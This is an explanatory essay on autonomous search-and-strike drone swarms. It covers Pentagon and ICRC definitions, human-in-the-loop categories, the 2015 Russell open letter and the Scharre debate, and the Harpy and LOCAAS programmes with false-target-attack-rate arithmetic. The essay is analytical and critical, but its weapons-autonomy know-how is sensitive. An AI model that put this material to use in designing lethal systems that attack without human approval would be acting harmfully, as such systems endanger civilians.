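# Autonomous search-and-strike drone swarms: the technology of the mid-2010s and what a cooperative system requires

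## What a search-and-strike swarm is, and the terms needed to discuss it

An autonomous search-and-strike drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that could fly to an area, look for targets, divide them among themselves and attack, without a person choosing each target. Armed forces have flown drones by remote control for decades, and since the early 1990s a few have owned weapons that find and attack an enemy radar on their own. A swarm would combine these two technologies and add cooperation between the aircraft.

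Militaries want autonomous swarms partly to reduce the number of people needed to operate drones. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, cites an estimate that keeping a single Predator, a large American remotely flown aircraft, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. The other main reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), is to operate in denied environments, areas where jamming or distance leaves a drone without radio links or satellite navigation. A remote pilot cannot control a drone that has lost its radio link.

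### One mission, step by step

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a group of drones to attack it. When the drones arrive twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered to find cover. This example comes from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), where it shows a gap in American policy. It also shows how much work remains after the drones are launched.

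The drones first have to *reach the area*. Today a pilot at a ground station flies the aircraft there, or enters a route for the autopilot to follow. Software can handle this part of the flight fairly easily while satellite navigation works. Without satellite navigation, each drone has to estimate its position from cameras or motion sensors while also keeping clear of the others.

The next step is the *search*. A human camera operator follows roads and tree lines and goes back to anything odd. Software has to plan a path that covers the area, record which parts have been covered and, with several aircraft, divide the area so that two of them don't search the same field while another is missed.

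To *detect* something is only to notice that it is there. An operator might see a warm patch under the trees, while software has to distinguish that patch from the warm rocks and farm machinery in the sensor data.

*Identifying* an object is harder. A person can look from another angle, wait, or ask an intelligence officer whose vehicle it is. The software equivalent is automatic target recognition, which assigns an object seen by a sensor to a class of target. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that such software compares patterns in the data with stored examples, and found that its performance fell rapidly in cluttered scenes and bad weather. The software's mistakes were also unlike human ones. In one experiment, a vision system labelled a lion as a library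 after the picture was altered too slightly for the eye to see. Even a correct label of "tank" does not establish whose tank it is, whether the crew is trying to surrender, or who else is sheltering beside it.

The next step is to *decide* whether to attack. With a remotely flown drone, an operator or commander watches the scene on a screen and weighs the target's value, the danger to civilians and the rules in force. Software can only apply a rule that people set earlier, such as attacking anything that matches a given class inside a given area before a given time, so people make the judgment before anyone has seen the target.

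When several drones are available for a job, the group has to decide which one does it. Human crews settle this by radio. A swarm does it through task allocation, the process of deciding which member does which job, and must repeat the process whenever a drone is lost or a new target appears. A person can still decide whether to attack while software assigns the drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of an operator who authorises an attack on a target and lets the swarm choose which unit carries it out, based on its distance and what it carries.

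During the *attack*, an operator usually steers the drone, watches and can call off the strike. With terminal guidance, also called last-mile autonomy, software steers in the last seconds towards a target that a person has chosen. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (an expendable armed aircraft that waits over an area before it attacks), could follow a chosen target after the data link failed. Operators still did most of the flying and handed over control only for the final dive.

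The last task is to *assess* the result. A crew looks at the target and decides whether to strike again. An expendable drone cannot inspect its own hit, so another aircraft has to look, tell a damaged tank from a destroyed one, and feed the result back into target assignment. Otherwise the group may send a second drone at a burning hull and leave a working tank alone.

### Swarms, mass attacks and light shows

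A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another. The number of drones is a poor guide to whether a group is a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts would call two aircraft a swarm, while others require at least forty. Their own list of features includes mass (a large number of units), diversity among the units, collaborative behaviour, communication within the group, and autonomy without a central controller. The communication need not be by radio, since fish in a school coordinate by watching their neighbours.

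Many impressive drone displays fail this test. Intel set a record at the 2018 Winter Olympics with a light show of 1,218 drones, but an external computer commanded each one, and the drones made no decisions of their own. A mass attack fails the test for a similar reason. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites the so-called swarm attacks on a Russian airbase, a Syrian military convoy and Saudi oil fields. People coordinated those attacks, and the drones did not communicate or cooperate with each other.

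Light shows, mass attacks and swarms differ in what happens when one drone drops out. A light show is left with a hole in its picture. In a mass attack, the other drones carry on as before, and the lost drone's target escapes unless the planners sent a spare. In a swarm, another member takes over the lost drone's job. An outsider can rarely test this. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that without knowing the algorithms, it is hard to tell a swarm from a large group of drones that do not cooperate, so footage of fifty aircraft in formation is weak evidence of a swarm.

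Some roboticists would call the group in the tank example a "team", because its members have set roles and a common plan, and would keep "swarm" for groups whose behaviour emerges from simple local rules. Others find the distinction confusing. Either way, the roles matter. A searcher is a drone in a cooperating group whose task is to find and identify possible targets. A hunter is a drone in the same group whose task is to go to a reported target and attack it. (In the older military phrase "hunter-killer" the hunter does the finding, so the word needs some care.)

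Nothing forces a designer to split the work. A loitering munition that looks for its own target does both jobs. But the jobs pull an aircraft in different directions:

- A searcher benefits from good sensors with a wide view. A hunter that already has a location can manage with a simpler sensor pointing forwards.
- Searching can take hours and an attack takes minutes. Weight that a searcher would use for fuel or batteries, a hunter can use for its warhead.
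- A hunter usually destroys itself. If every hunter carried the best camera, each attack would destroy one, whereas a searcher can bring its camera home.

Splitting search and strike between different drones has drawbacks. The searcher's report has to reach the hunter, which then has to pick out the same object from others that look like it, and the object may have moved. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also note that swarms of unlike units are said to be harder to build than swarms of identical ones.

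### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

None of this yet settles whether the drones sent after the tanks are autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

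The directive defines the second category, semi-autonomous weapons, broadly. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and guide itself to the target in the final phase, provided that an operator decides what to attack. The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch. For these, the U.S. Department of Defense relies on procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

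The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes them as weapons that "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". It adds that, after activation, the weapon applies force when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

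The ICRC therefore counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones, while the Pentagon's directive does not cover them. Both agree that self-navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous. The ICRC says the same of locking on to a target that someone has defined beforehand.

The case of the scattered tanks shows a less obvious difference. The Pentagon allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security finds it unclear whether the drones may still hunt the tanks one by one after the formation breaks up, and whether a broad class such as "any armored vehicle" could count as a group. The directive's glossary says that neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank is a specific target group, which answers the second question and largely answers the first. A sensor can match the shape of a tank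 model, but the shape doesn't show whether a tank belonged to the formation seen twenty minutes earlier. Unless the drones have some other way to tell, they are attacking a type of target, and on a strict reading they have become autonomous weapons in mid-mission. The ICRC's wording leads to that conclusion more directly, because it makes a weapon autonomous if a match with the general profile of a tank triggers the strike, whatever the operator intended at launch.

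Neither definition requires the weapon to be intelligent. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which played on its own without being self-aware. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry adopted a much stricter definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". A mine would not meet that definition. Because definitions differ this much, governments that argue about "autonomous weapons" may have different objects in mind.

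### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses another vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle of choosing a target and attacking it. Human Rights Watch defined three levels of human control in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". With a human *on* the loop, the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction.

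The first of these corresponds closely to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons. But as Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out, the Pentagon's "autonomous" covers both the second and the third, so it includes supervised weapons. Human Rights Watch called some supervised weapons "fully autonomous" where the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The same concern applies strongly to swarms, because an operator who has a few seconds to check each of twenty attacks, over a link that keeps failing, has little practical ability to veto them.

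The same aircraft can also change category without any change to its hardware, because the category depends on what its users let it do as well as on what it can do. A manufacturer's brochure usually describes only the weapon's capabilities. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission with an operator on the loop. But Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target, which puts the human back in the loop.

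DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea is no longer useful now that systems have become more complex. That seems too strong, since it still matters a great deal whether a person approves each attack. The problem is applying one label to an entire weapon.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that calling a whole system autonomous is "imprecise, if not meaningless", and that what matters is which tasks the machine performs by itself. A drone might navigate unsupervised, show each possible tank to an operator for approval, and then home in alone. The human is in the loop for the second task and out of it for the other two. This arrangement can change during a flight, for example when a link fails. Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded the autonomous functions of 381 military systems, not only the few that would meet some definition of an autonomous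 weapon. Describing autonomy task by task also guards against a common mistake in reading demonstrations, which is to see one function work and assume the machine can perform the others.

In 2015, the year in which AI researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons were feasible within years, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Nature* that the components for such weapons already existed and only had to be combined. His claim was about the separate functions. It is harder to establish whether anyone had built, or has since built, a system that performs them together. If each of the eight steps works nine times in ten and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds only about 43 percent of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). Real failures are not independent. If a searcher mistakes a tractor for a tank, it passes the mistake to the allocation software, which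 sends a hunter that may home in on the tractor perfectly, with every function after the first error working as designed. So for each weapon, flight programme and strike from the 1990s to 2026, one has to ask which functions it performed, under what conditions, which ones people or simulations supplied, and what happened where one function had to rely on another.

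## The 2015 claim that the parts already existed, and the replies to it

Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a May 2015 comment in *Nature* that AI researchers soon had to take a position for or against lethal autonomous weapons. He wrote that existing components could already provide the physical platform, perception, motor control, navigation, mapping, tactical decisions and long-term planning, and that "they just need to be combined." He said deployment would be feasible within years, not decades. His example was an armed quadcopter that could search a city for enemy combatants and kill them.

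As evidence, he cited self-driving cars and DQN, a DeepMind program that had learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score. He thought these technologies together could support search-and-destroy missions in a city. He also cited two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as signs of what the military had in mind. Fast Lightweight Autonomy aimed to fly small rotorcraft at speed through buildings, and CODE aimed to let teams of aircraft carry out strike missions while jamming cut them off from their commanders.

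This evidence is uneven. The DARPA programmes had only just begun, so they showed that the Pentagon wanted these capabilities but not that anyone could build them. DQN was a real achievement, but it played games with a simple screen, a running score and unlimited retries. It also scored almost nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, which rewards the player only after a long chain of correct moves. That result weakens the case for including long-term planning in the list.

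Self-driving cars were better evidence, since they had to perceive real streets. But Boulanin and Verbruggen still called them an emerging technology in 2017, when Tesla expected to sell them widely in 2018 and Toyota and Ford in 2020. Engineers knew how to make a car drive itself around a factory or along a motorway. Driving through a city centre in all weathers was much harder, because no programmer can model every combination of events. Russell had chosen a city as his setting. Self-driving cars also have an easier task in one respect, because other road users don't normally try to deceive them.

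### The open letter

In July Russell's argument led to an open letter on autonomous weapons, which he and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, announced at a conference in Buenos Aires. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, organised it. By the time of the announcement, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives a later count of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from researchers in the field.

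The signatories of the open letter, printed in full in The Conversation's *Open letter* (2015), repeated Russell's forecast almost word for word, saying that deployment was "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". They gave no technical evidence for this, and they changed the example. Russell had written of enemy combatants, but their quadcopters would hunt people "meeting certain pre-defined criteria", which is a much easier job. To recognise a combatant, a machine has to interpret what someone is doing and why, whereas a pre-defined criterion could be a face in a database or presence in a certain street.

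The signatories also argued that autonomous weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, so once any major power pushed ahead, they would become cheap to mass-produce and would reach the black market. They would be "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Russell, Tegmark and Walsh defended the letter in similar terms in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, warning of low-cost micro-robots that could kill thousands of people anonymously. The letter does not mention cooperation between drones, and its forecast would come true if quadcopters could each find and attack a target without communicating with one another.

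CNAS (2015) replied that governments would first have to settle their definitions. At a recent UN meeting, some had argued that autonomous weapons were already in service, while Britain held that they "do not and may never" exist. On the British view, even Russell's quadcopter would probably not have counted as an autonomous weapon.

### What the claim contains

Russell's sentence makes a claim about components and, through the word "just", a claim about how hard they are to join. The letter adds a claim about price and spread. Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

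Showing that the components exist means showing that each function works under the conditions of the mission, on equipment that the aircraft can lift. A program that recognises vehicles when run on a rack of laboratory computers is not yet a component for a small drone. This limit still applied seven years after the 2015 claim, when the World Economic Forum (2022) published an estimate that a fully autonomous drone still had to be a quadcopter about 50 centimetres across because of the processing and power it needed, and that drones of a few centimetres would have to wait for special low-power chips.

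The claim that joining the parts is engineering, not research, needs a different sort of evidence. A team has to build the complete system using methods it already knows and report what failed when it combined the parts. If it has to invent a new method for recognising targets, or for agreeing which drone goes where, then joining the parts was research.

Judging the price and spread of such weapons requires records of how many exist, what each one costs, and whether anyone outside a rich state's laboratories has made or bought them. A single prototype, however well it flies, provides almost no evidence of either.

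### The more cautious assessments

In December 2015 Jeffrey Caton surveyed autonomous weapons for the U.S. Army War College. He agreed with Russell in part, writing that engineers had solved many of the basic problems of movement, sensing, navigation and communication "at the prototype level" in the 1980s and 1990s, and that combat had since refined the results. But he said "significant technological challenges" remained, citing official studies that identified them. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had listed six areas where autonomy needed to advance, including perception, planning and coordination between several machines. All three correspond to something on Russell's list or in the programmes he cited.

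Caton also reported an Army research consortium's blunt account of its own robots. They had no representation of the mission as a whole, so a robot might keep trying to reach a place that no longer mattered. They had no model of their own behaviour and could not explain what they were doing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Russell because these were ground vehicles, which face more obstacles than aircraft, but a drone would still need to determine whether its target mattered.

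The same survey describes Future Combat Systems, a $200 billion Army programme to connect 18 systems, ten of them uncrewed, through a central network. The Army cancelled it in 2009 and salvaged little from a decade of work. Large programmes fail for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that the systems could not be integrated, but it suggests that the word "just" in the 2015 claim was optimistic.

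Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen judged that limited perception was the most important obstacle to using robots outside simple, predictable or well-controlled settings. Software could recognise that a person was walking, but not why. The basic method of automatic target recognition had not changed since the 1970s, and in most systems it could identify only large and distinctive objects such as tanks, aircraft, submarines and radars. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons that used it to detect people, and they could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

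Progress was slow partly for lack of data. Recognition software needs examples of the target against many backgrounds and in many kinds of weather, and armed forces often classify such collections, which keeps them from the researchers who could use them. Machine learning promised to help, but its behaviour on unfamiliar data was so hard to predict that developers had kept it to experiments. (DQN was a product of machine learning, so one of Russell's main exhibits belonged to a technique that no military was known to have fielded in a weapon.)

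Cooperation was no further along, since every system in the SIPRI dataset that could work as part of a swarm was still in development or demonstration. Flying in formation was fairly simple because each aircraft only has to keep its distance from the others, but dividing targets among them was still being researched. Small drones also had short-lived batteries and little computing power, so they had trouble running the software that would make them autonomous. This fits a 2014 study of swarms by Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that a true swarm would need advanced algorithms that let its members communicate and "vote" on how to attack.

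The two sides were using different standards, so none of this flatly contradicts Russell. Boulanin and Verbruggen asked whether weapons could operate safely and reliably in complex surroundings against an enemy who tries to fool them, while Russell asked whether someone could build and deploy them. An army that has to obey the law of war needs software that can tell combatants from civilians, but a group that does not care whom it kills can do without it. Boulanin and Verbruggen agreed with Russell that anyone could buy nearly all the hardware, and they called the conversion of civilian robots into weapons by non-state groups an imminent humanitarian risk.

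### *Slaughterbots* and the argument with Scharre

The Future of Life Institute released the short film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017, during UN meetings on autonomous weapons. In the film, an executive demonstrates a tiny drone that uses facial recognition to find and kill a person. Attackers then obtain the drones and use swarms of them to murder politicians and students. Kallenborn's study for the U.S. Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. It also quotes Russell, who said the film was meant to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

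Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (Crowder, 2018, *Don't fear the robopocalypse*). His *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), called the film effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". Russell and three co-authors replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*.

The two sides were closer on feasibility than their titles suggest. Scharre accepted that the technology existed, as Mind Matters (2018) pointed out, and he saw no way to keep it from terrorists. Yet a few months later the Carnegie Council, introducing Scharre's talk *Army of None* (2018), said the technology was "not there yet" for a drone that could go out, find the enemy and attack without asking permission. Both statements can be true if they concern different machines, since a small drone that flies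 at a face it recognises is far simpler than a military aircraft that takes over every combat function.

Russell often had the simpler machine in mind. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that colleagues who worked on drones could build, as a class project, a weapon that would enter a building, find one person and kill them. He also updated his list of parts: "Skydio plus self-driving cars plus AlphaStar more or less covers it." Skydio's consumer drone, which steers itself around obstacles, is stronger evidence than anything in the 2015 comment, because it combined perception and navigation on a small aircraft outdoors. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, has the same weakness as DQN, since it did not have to pick out tanks hidden among farm machinery. Russell also said that the Swiss defence ministry had made some of these weapons and found that they worked. That could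 be the best evidence, but his remark does not make clear whether the Swiss devices found their own targets or were only shown to be lethal. None of these examples involves drones that cooperate.

Scharre also complained that the film assumed there were no defences. Governments were already developing ways to stop small drones, and he thought that something as simple as chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. Russell and his co-authors doubted that anyone had a cheap defence for a wide area. The two sides were picturing different targets, since wire can protect a building but not a crowd in the street. Undark's 2024 article *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* reports that the American company Fortem has a drone in use in Ukraine that catches other drones in a net, and that the company is still working on a way to stop swarms.

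The World Economic Forum article notes that a drone with no communication link gives a defender nothing to jam or trace. But Kallenborn observes that drones in a swarm have to communicate with one another, and a defender can try to disrupt that. A thousand independent drones might therefore be harder to jam than a thousand cooperating ones, though they would waste more attacks on the same targets.

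On *mass production*, Scharre found it implausible that governments would manufacture tiny lethal drones by the million as weapons of mass destruction. Russell and his co-authors answered that a small anti-personnel model of the Switchblade was already in mass production, and that an arms race would push costs down. The Switchblade shows that an army will buy small flying munitions in quantity, but an operator chose its targets, so it is not evidence that anyone was mass-producing autonomous ones. Kallenborn expects costs to rise as swarms become more sophisticated, since better control software, longer range and larger payloads all cost money.

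In his own case for a treaty, Russell also assumes that mass production can be avoided. He told Crowder (2017) that anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons on the internet, but that the convention against these weapons has prevented people from making them in bulk. If he is right, knowing how to build a weapon is not enough to make it common, and the letter's prediction of cheap weapons everywhere depends on governments choosing to start the arms race.

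The remaining question is who would build it. Scharre rejected the film's premises that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. The evidence available to Breaking Defense in 2019 was mixed. The Islamic State group had used small drones as flying bombs, and someone had tried to kill Venezuela's president with two exploding drones. Those attacks show that armed drones had spread, but not that autonomous ones had. Kallenborn says the barrier to building swarms is low, since engineering students at MIT built some of the earliest. Yet he considers making off-the-shelf drones communicate and adjust to one another a significant technical challenge, especially for non-state groups. The two remarks are consistent if a student swarm flies in friendly airspace and does not have to find hidden targets.

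Scharre has the stronger argument about the film as a forecast, since its plot requires all four of the assumptions he disputes to hold at once, but Russell is more convincing on the narrower question of whether a crude version was within reach. The exchange hardly addressed whether drones could search together, share what they found and divide up the attacks.

### What would count as evidence

Actual flights and strikes can settle more of this than further argument can, if each is counted only as evidence for the claim it bears on. A flight or strike supports the claim about components when an aircraft performs a function by itself, outdoors, on objects that no one has arranged to make them easy to detect.

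The claim that the parts could be combined requires more evidence. Several functions have to run in sequence on real aircraft, each using the output of the one before, without a person correcting errors or a simulation replacing a missing function. For a search-and-strike swarm, the sequence has to include the handover from searcher to hunter. How the builders achieved this also matters. If they assembled known methods on an ordinary schedule, Russell was right to write "just". Evidence that the systems are cheap and widespread has to come from production figures, prices and the identity of the users.

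"Years, not decades" also sets a rough deadline. On a strict reading, it was July 2025, ten years after the letter; a looser reading might extend it to 2035. The forecast concerned feasibility, so a government that decides not to deploy such weapons for legal or political reasons does not refute it. A reported autonomous attack confirms it only if someone can establish that no person chose the target, which is hard to do from outside. UN investigators reported that a drone may have attacked militia fighters in Libya on its own in 2020, but Undark notes that it is difficult to prove there was no human somewhere in the loop.

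## Harpy and LOCAAS, weapons built to search and strike alone

Weapons that choose their own targets were on sale two decades before the open letter. The best known is Harpy, which Israel Aircraft Industries developed to destroy the radars of air-defence batteries. It entered service in the 1990s. LOCAAS, an American munition from the same decade, was meant to destroy tanks and missile launchers. It found and attacked targets in tests, but the US Air Force never bought it. Both weapons show how much of the search, identification and attack a single aircraft could do before 2015, and why radars were so much easier targets than vehicles. They provide no evidence about cooperation because each works alone.

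### Harpy

A crew launches Harpy from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It flies there on its own and circles while its receiver picks up radio signals. If a signal matches a radar type in its memory, the aircraft dives into the source. No operator sees the target or approves the attack, so Harpy is an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's definition and the ICRC's.

The electronics of the 1990s could do this because a working radar has to transmit. Each radar model has a typical frequency and pulse pattern, so software can identify it by comparing a few measurements with a list. The signal also gives the direction to fly in. A camera image is much harder to interpret, since a tank looks different from every side and may be half hidden by a hedge. Harpy's designers avoided most of this perception problem by choosing radars as the target. Boulanin and Verbruggen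 found that perception was still the main bottleneck in 2017.

The signal identifies only the radar, though, so people still have to judge the danger to anyone nearby before launch. Relying on that earlier judgement is less risky with radars than with vehicles, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar.

Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 49 systems in service by 2017 that could detect and attack targets without human intervention, about one in eight of the 381 in their dataset. Most of these were defensive, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Weapons that go out and look for a target were much rarer. They found only four loitering munitions in use that could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves. All four were Israeli, and three of them were Harpy and its successors, which home in on radars. In two decades, then, hardly any weapons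 had entered service that searched as Harpy did but for targets other than radars.

### LOCAAS and the search for vehicles

The US Air Force had also tried to build a weapon that could search and strike alone. Its main problem was the mobile missile launcher, which fires and then drives away. Gillen (2001), in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), describes what follows a launch. A satellite detects it and passes an estimated position to a command aircraft, which looks for a nearby combat aircraft to send there. If the launcher can drive off in any direction, the area where it might be grows with the square of the time this takes.

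An ordinary guided bomb is useless here because it needs the target's precise position. *LOCAAS Meets Warfighter Needs*, a briefing slide for industry that the Federation of American Scientists put online, gives this as the reason for a new weapon. The slide also says that the weapon's target recognition would have to be robust because of limits on collateral damage.

The weapon was the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS. A bomber or fighter would release several of them, and each would fly back and forth over its part of the area, scanning the ground with a laser radar, which uses pulses of laser light to measure the distance to many points and build a three-dimensional picture of an object. Software would compare the object's shape with those of known targets. If it found a match, the munition would attack, destroying itself.

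*Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, a reference page last updated in September 2006, traces the programme to the mid-1990s, when its aim was an anti-tank weapon for bombers. The Air Force soon widened it to other targets. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that an unpowered version was tested under an earlier effort, begun in 1990. In the last of three test flights, a Cessna released the weapon 1.8 kilometres from a group of vehicles, and the weapon picked out a Scud missile launcher from among tanks. The manufacturer said that it would have scored a direct hit if it had carried a warhead.

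This was a good result for a small aircraft of the 1990s, but the test was easy. The weapon was released so close to the vehicles that it hardly had to search. A Scud launcher is a long truck with a missile on its back, so it is easy to pick out from a row of tanks. The test didn't show whether the weapon could tell a launcher from a fuel tanker or a timber lorry, which is harder.

In December 1998 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth $32.9 million to build and test a powered version. FAS's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the aims. The weapon was to search for, identify and destroy missile launchers, air-defence batteries and armoured vehicles, all by itself. It had to distinguish one class of target from another, and targets from non-combatants. It also had to cost less than $30,000, in 1994 dollars, if the Air Force bought 12,000 of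 them. The signatories of the 2015 letter predicted cheap, mass-produced autonomous weapons, and here the Pentagon was planning for one in the 1990s. (A target price is a hope, of course, and nobody ever produced LOCAAS in quantity.)

The plan also included tests in which an aircraft would carry the seeker over the ground without releasing anything. According to FAS, there would be at least three such campaigns, each lasting four weeks in a different place, with the full range of targets and backgrounds. Such flights can provide more evidence of reliability than a few drops can, because the seeker passes over many more objects.

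Programme officials hoped to move quickly to full development. Norris reported that one route was to make LOCAAS a weapon for the Predator drone, and another was to include it in a wider programme of miniature munitions. In March 2003, according to *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, the current version passed its first complete test, autonomously searching for a target and destroying it. Another powered flight followed that year at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Lockheed Martin (2003) announced that the weapon, launched at high altitude, had spread its wings, started its engine, identified the correct target and guided itself to the point where a warhead would have detonated.

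Twelve years before Russell wrote that the components "just need to be combined", one small aircraft had combined several of them. It searched, detected, identified and attacked outdoors, with each function relying on the one before. This supports his claim more than the Atari games did. But the test took place on a military range with targets that the testers had set out, and the aircraft had no other aircraft to work with.

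### Why an operator was added

On 21 October 2005 Lockheed Martin flew LOCAAS with a person in control. A small propeller aircraft released it over Eglin, and it flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it searched a planned area and identified and reported targets, and that the Air Force laboratory supplied the operator. Space War's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) quotes a company vice president as saying that the test combined automatic identification, global data links, the operator's involvement and a "successful redirect of the weapon", meaning that someone on the ground sent it somewhere else after its release.

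*Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* gives the simplest explanation for the change. In many tactical situations nobody wants a fully autonomous attack with no option to intervene, so the company added a two-way satellite link. A commander may learn after launch that friendly troops have entered the area, or that a more important target has turned up elsewhere, but can't redirect the weapon without a link.

Savage, O'Neal and Brown (2006), engineers on the programme, described broader benefits in *Powered low cost autonomous attack system*. They wrote that one operator could monitor and control several cooperating munitions over the link, and that the munitions could also serve as reconnaissance aircraft and send back what they found. If a LOCAAS can only attack, a half-hour search that finds no target is wasted, but with a link the munition can still report where it found nothing.

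It is unclear whether the new LOCAAS was semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon with a person on the loop, because "involvement" and "monitor and control" fit either arrangement. The link also made the weapon vulnerable to jamming, a weakness the original design had avoided. If the munition attacks even when the link fails, its operator has control only while the link works.

### Why the Air Force dropped LOCAAS

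In September 2006 the Air Force had still not decided whether to buy LOCAAS. It never bought the weapon, and Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled. Barry Watts, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011) that by 2005 the programme appeared to have succeeded technically, but that the Air Force walked away "due to unease among senior airmen with autonomous battlefield robots".

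Watts added that the officers had failed to grasp the value of weapons that can find imprecisely located targets. His explanation may well be right, but he wanted LOCAAS to succeed, because he thought such weapons were the basic answer to an enemy who attacks American satellites and networks. By the time the Air Force made its choice, however, the weapon had an operator link that should have calmed some of the officers' unease. Either the link did not reassure them enough or other factors also mattered, such as the price, competition from other small bombs, or doubts about how well the recognition software would work outside a test range.

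It is even less clear why the Army's version ended. According to Watts, the technology survived for a time as the Loitering Attack Munition, part of a system for launching missiles from a box on the ground, until the Army terminated that system in April 2010. The launcher had been part of Future Combat Systems, a large programme the Army had cancelled the year before, so the munition could have ended as a result, without anyone having objected to its autonomy.

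The obstacle Watts describes was a lack of trust, so it does not count against the 2015 forecast, which was about feasibility. Whether LOCAAS worked well enough is a separate question, and answering it requires a number that can't be estimated from a handful of successful flights.

### The false target attack rate

That number is the false target attack rate, which measures how often a searching weapon attacks something that is not a target. Gillen defines it as the average number of munitions that attack falsely confirmed targets per square kilometre. It is the product of two quantities:

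false target attack rate = density of confusable objects × chance of attacking one after coming across it

The first factor depends on the landscape and the second on the weapon. If there is one confusable object in every 20 square kilometres and the software mistakes one in ten of them for a target, the rate is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per square kilometre, or one wrong attack for every 200 square kilometres searched. In a valley with ten times as many lorries and farm machines, the same weapon with the same software would have ten times the rate of wrong attacks.

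The rate matters so much because a munition can attack only once, and every object it could mistake for a target along the way is a chance to lose it. A reconnaissance drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank sends back a bad report and keeps flying. LOCAAS would have destroyed itself along with the tractor and never reached the real tank further on.

Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, another AFIT thesis, gives the mathematics for the simplest case. One munition searches an area that contains one real target at a random place, with confusable objects scattered at random around it. Let *x* be the false target attack rate multiplied by the area. The chance that the munition gets through the whole area without a wrong attack is e^(−*x*). The chance that it reaches the real target before it has thrown itself away on something else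 is

(1 − e^(−*x*)) / *x*

FAS gives the search area of one powered LOCAAS as 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres. At a false target attack rate of 0.001 per square kilometre, the formula gives a 95 percent chance of reaching the target. At 0.005 the chance falls to 76 percent, and at 0.02 to 40 percent. The munition must then recognise the target, but the false target attack rate has a larger effect on its overall success. Lowering the chance of recognition from 95 to 85 percent reduces overall success by about a tenth, while raising the false target attack rate from 0.005 to 0.02 cuts it almost in half. In an earlier analysis of the fleeing launcher case, which Gillen reproduces, the number of munitions needed for an 80 percent chance of success also rose steeply with the false target attack rate and was fairly insensitive to the chance of recognition.

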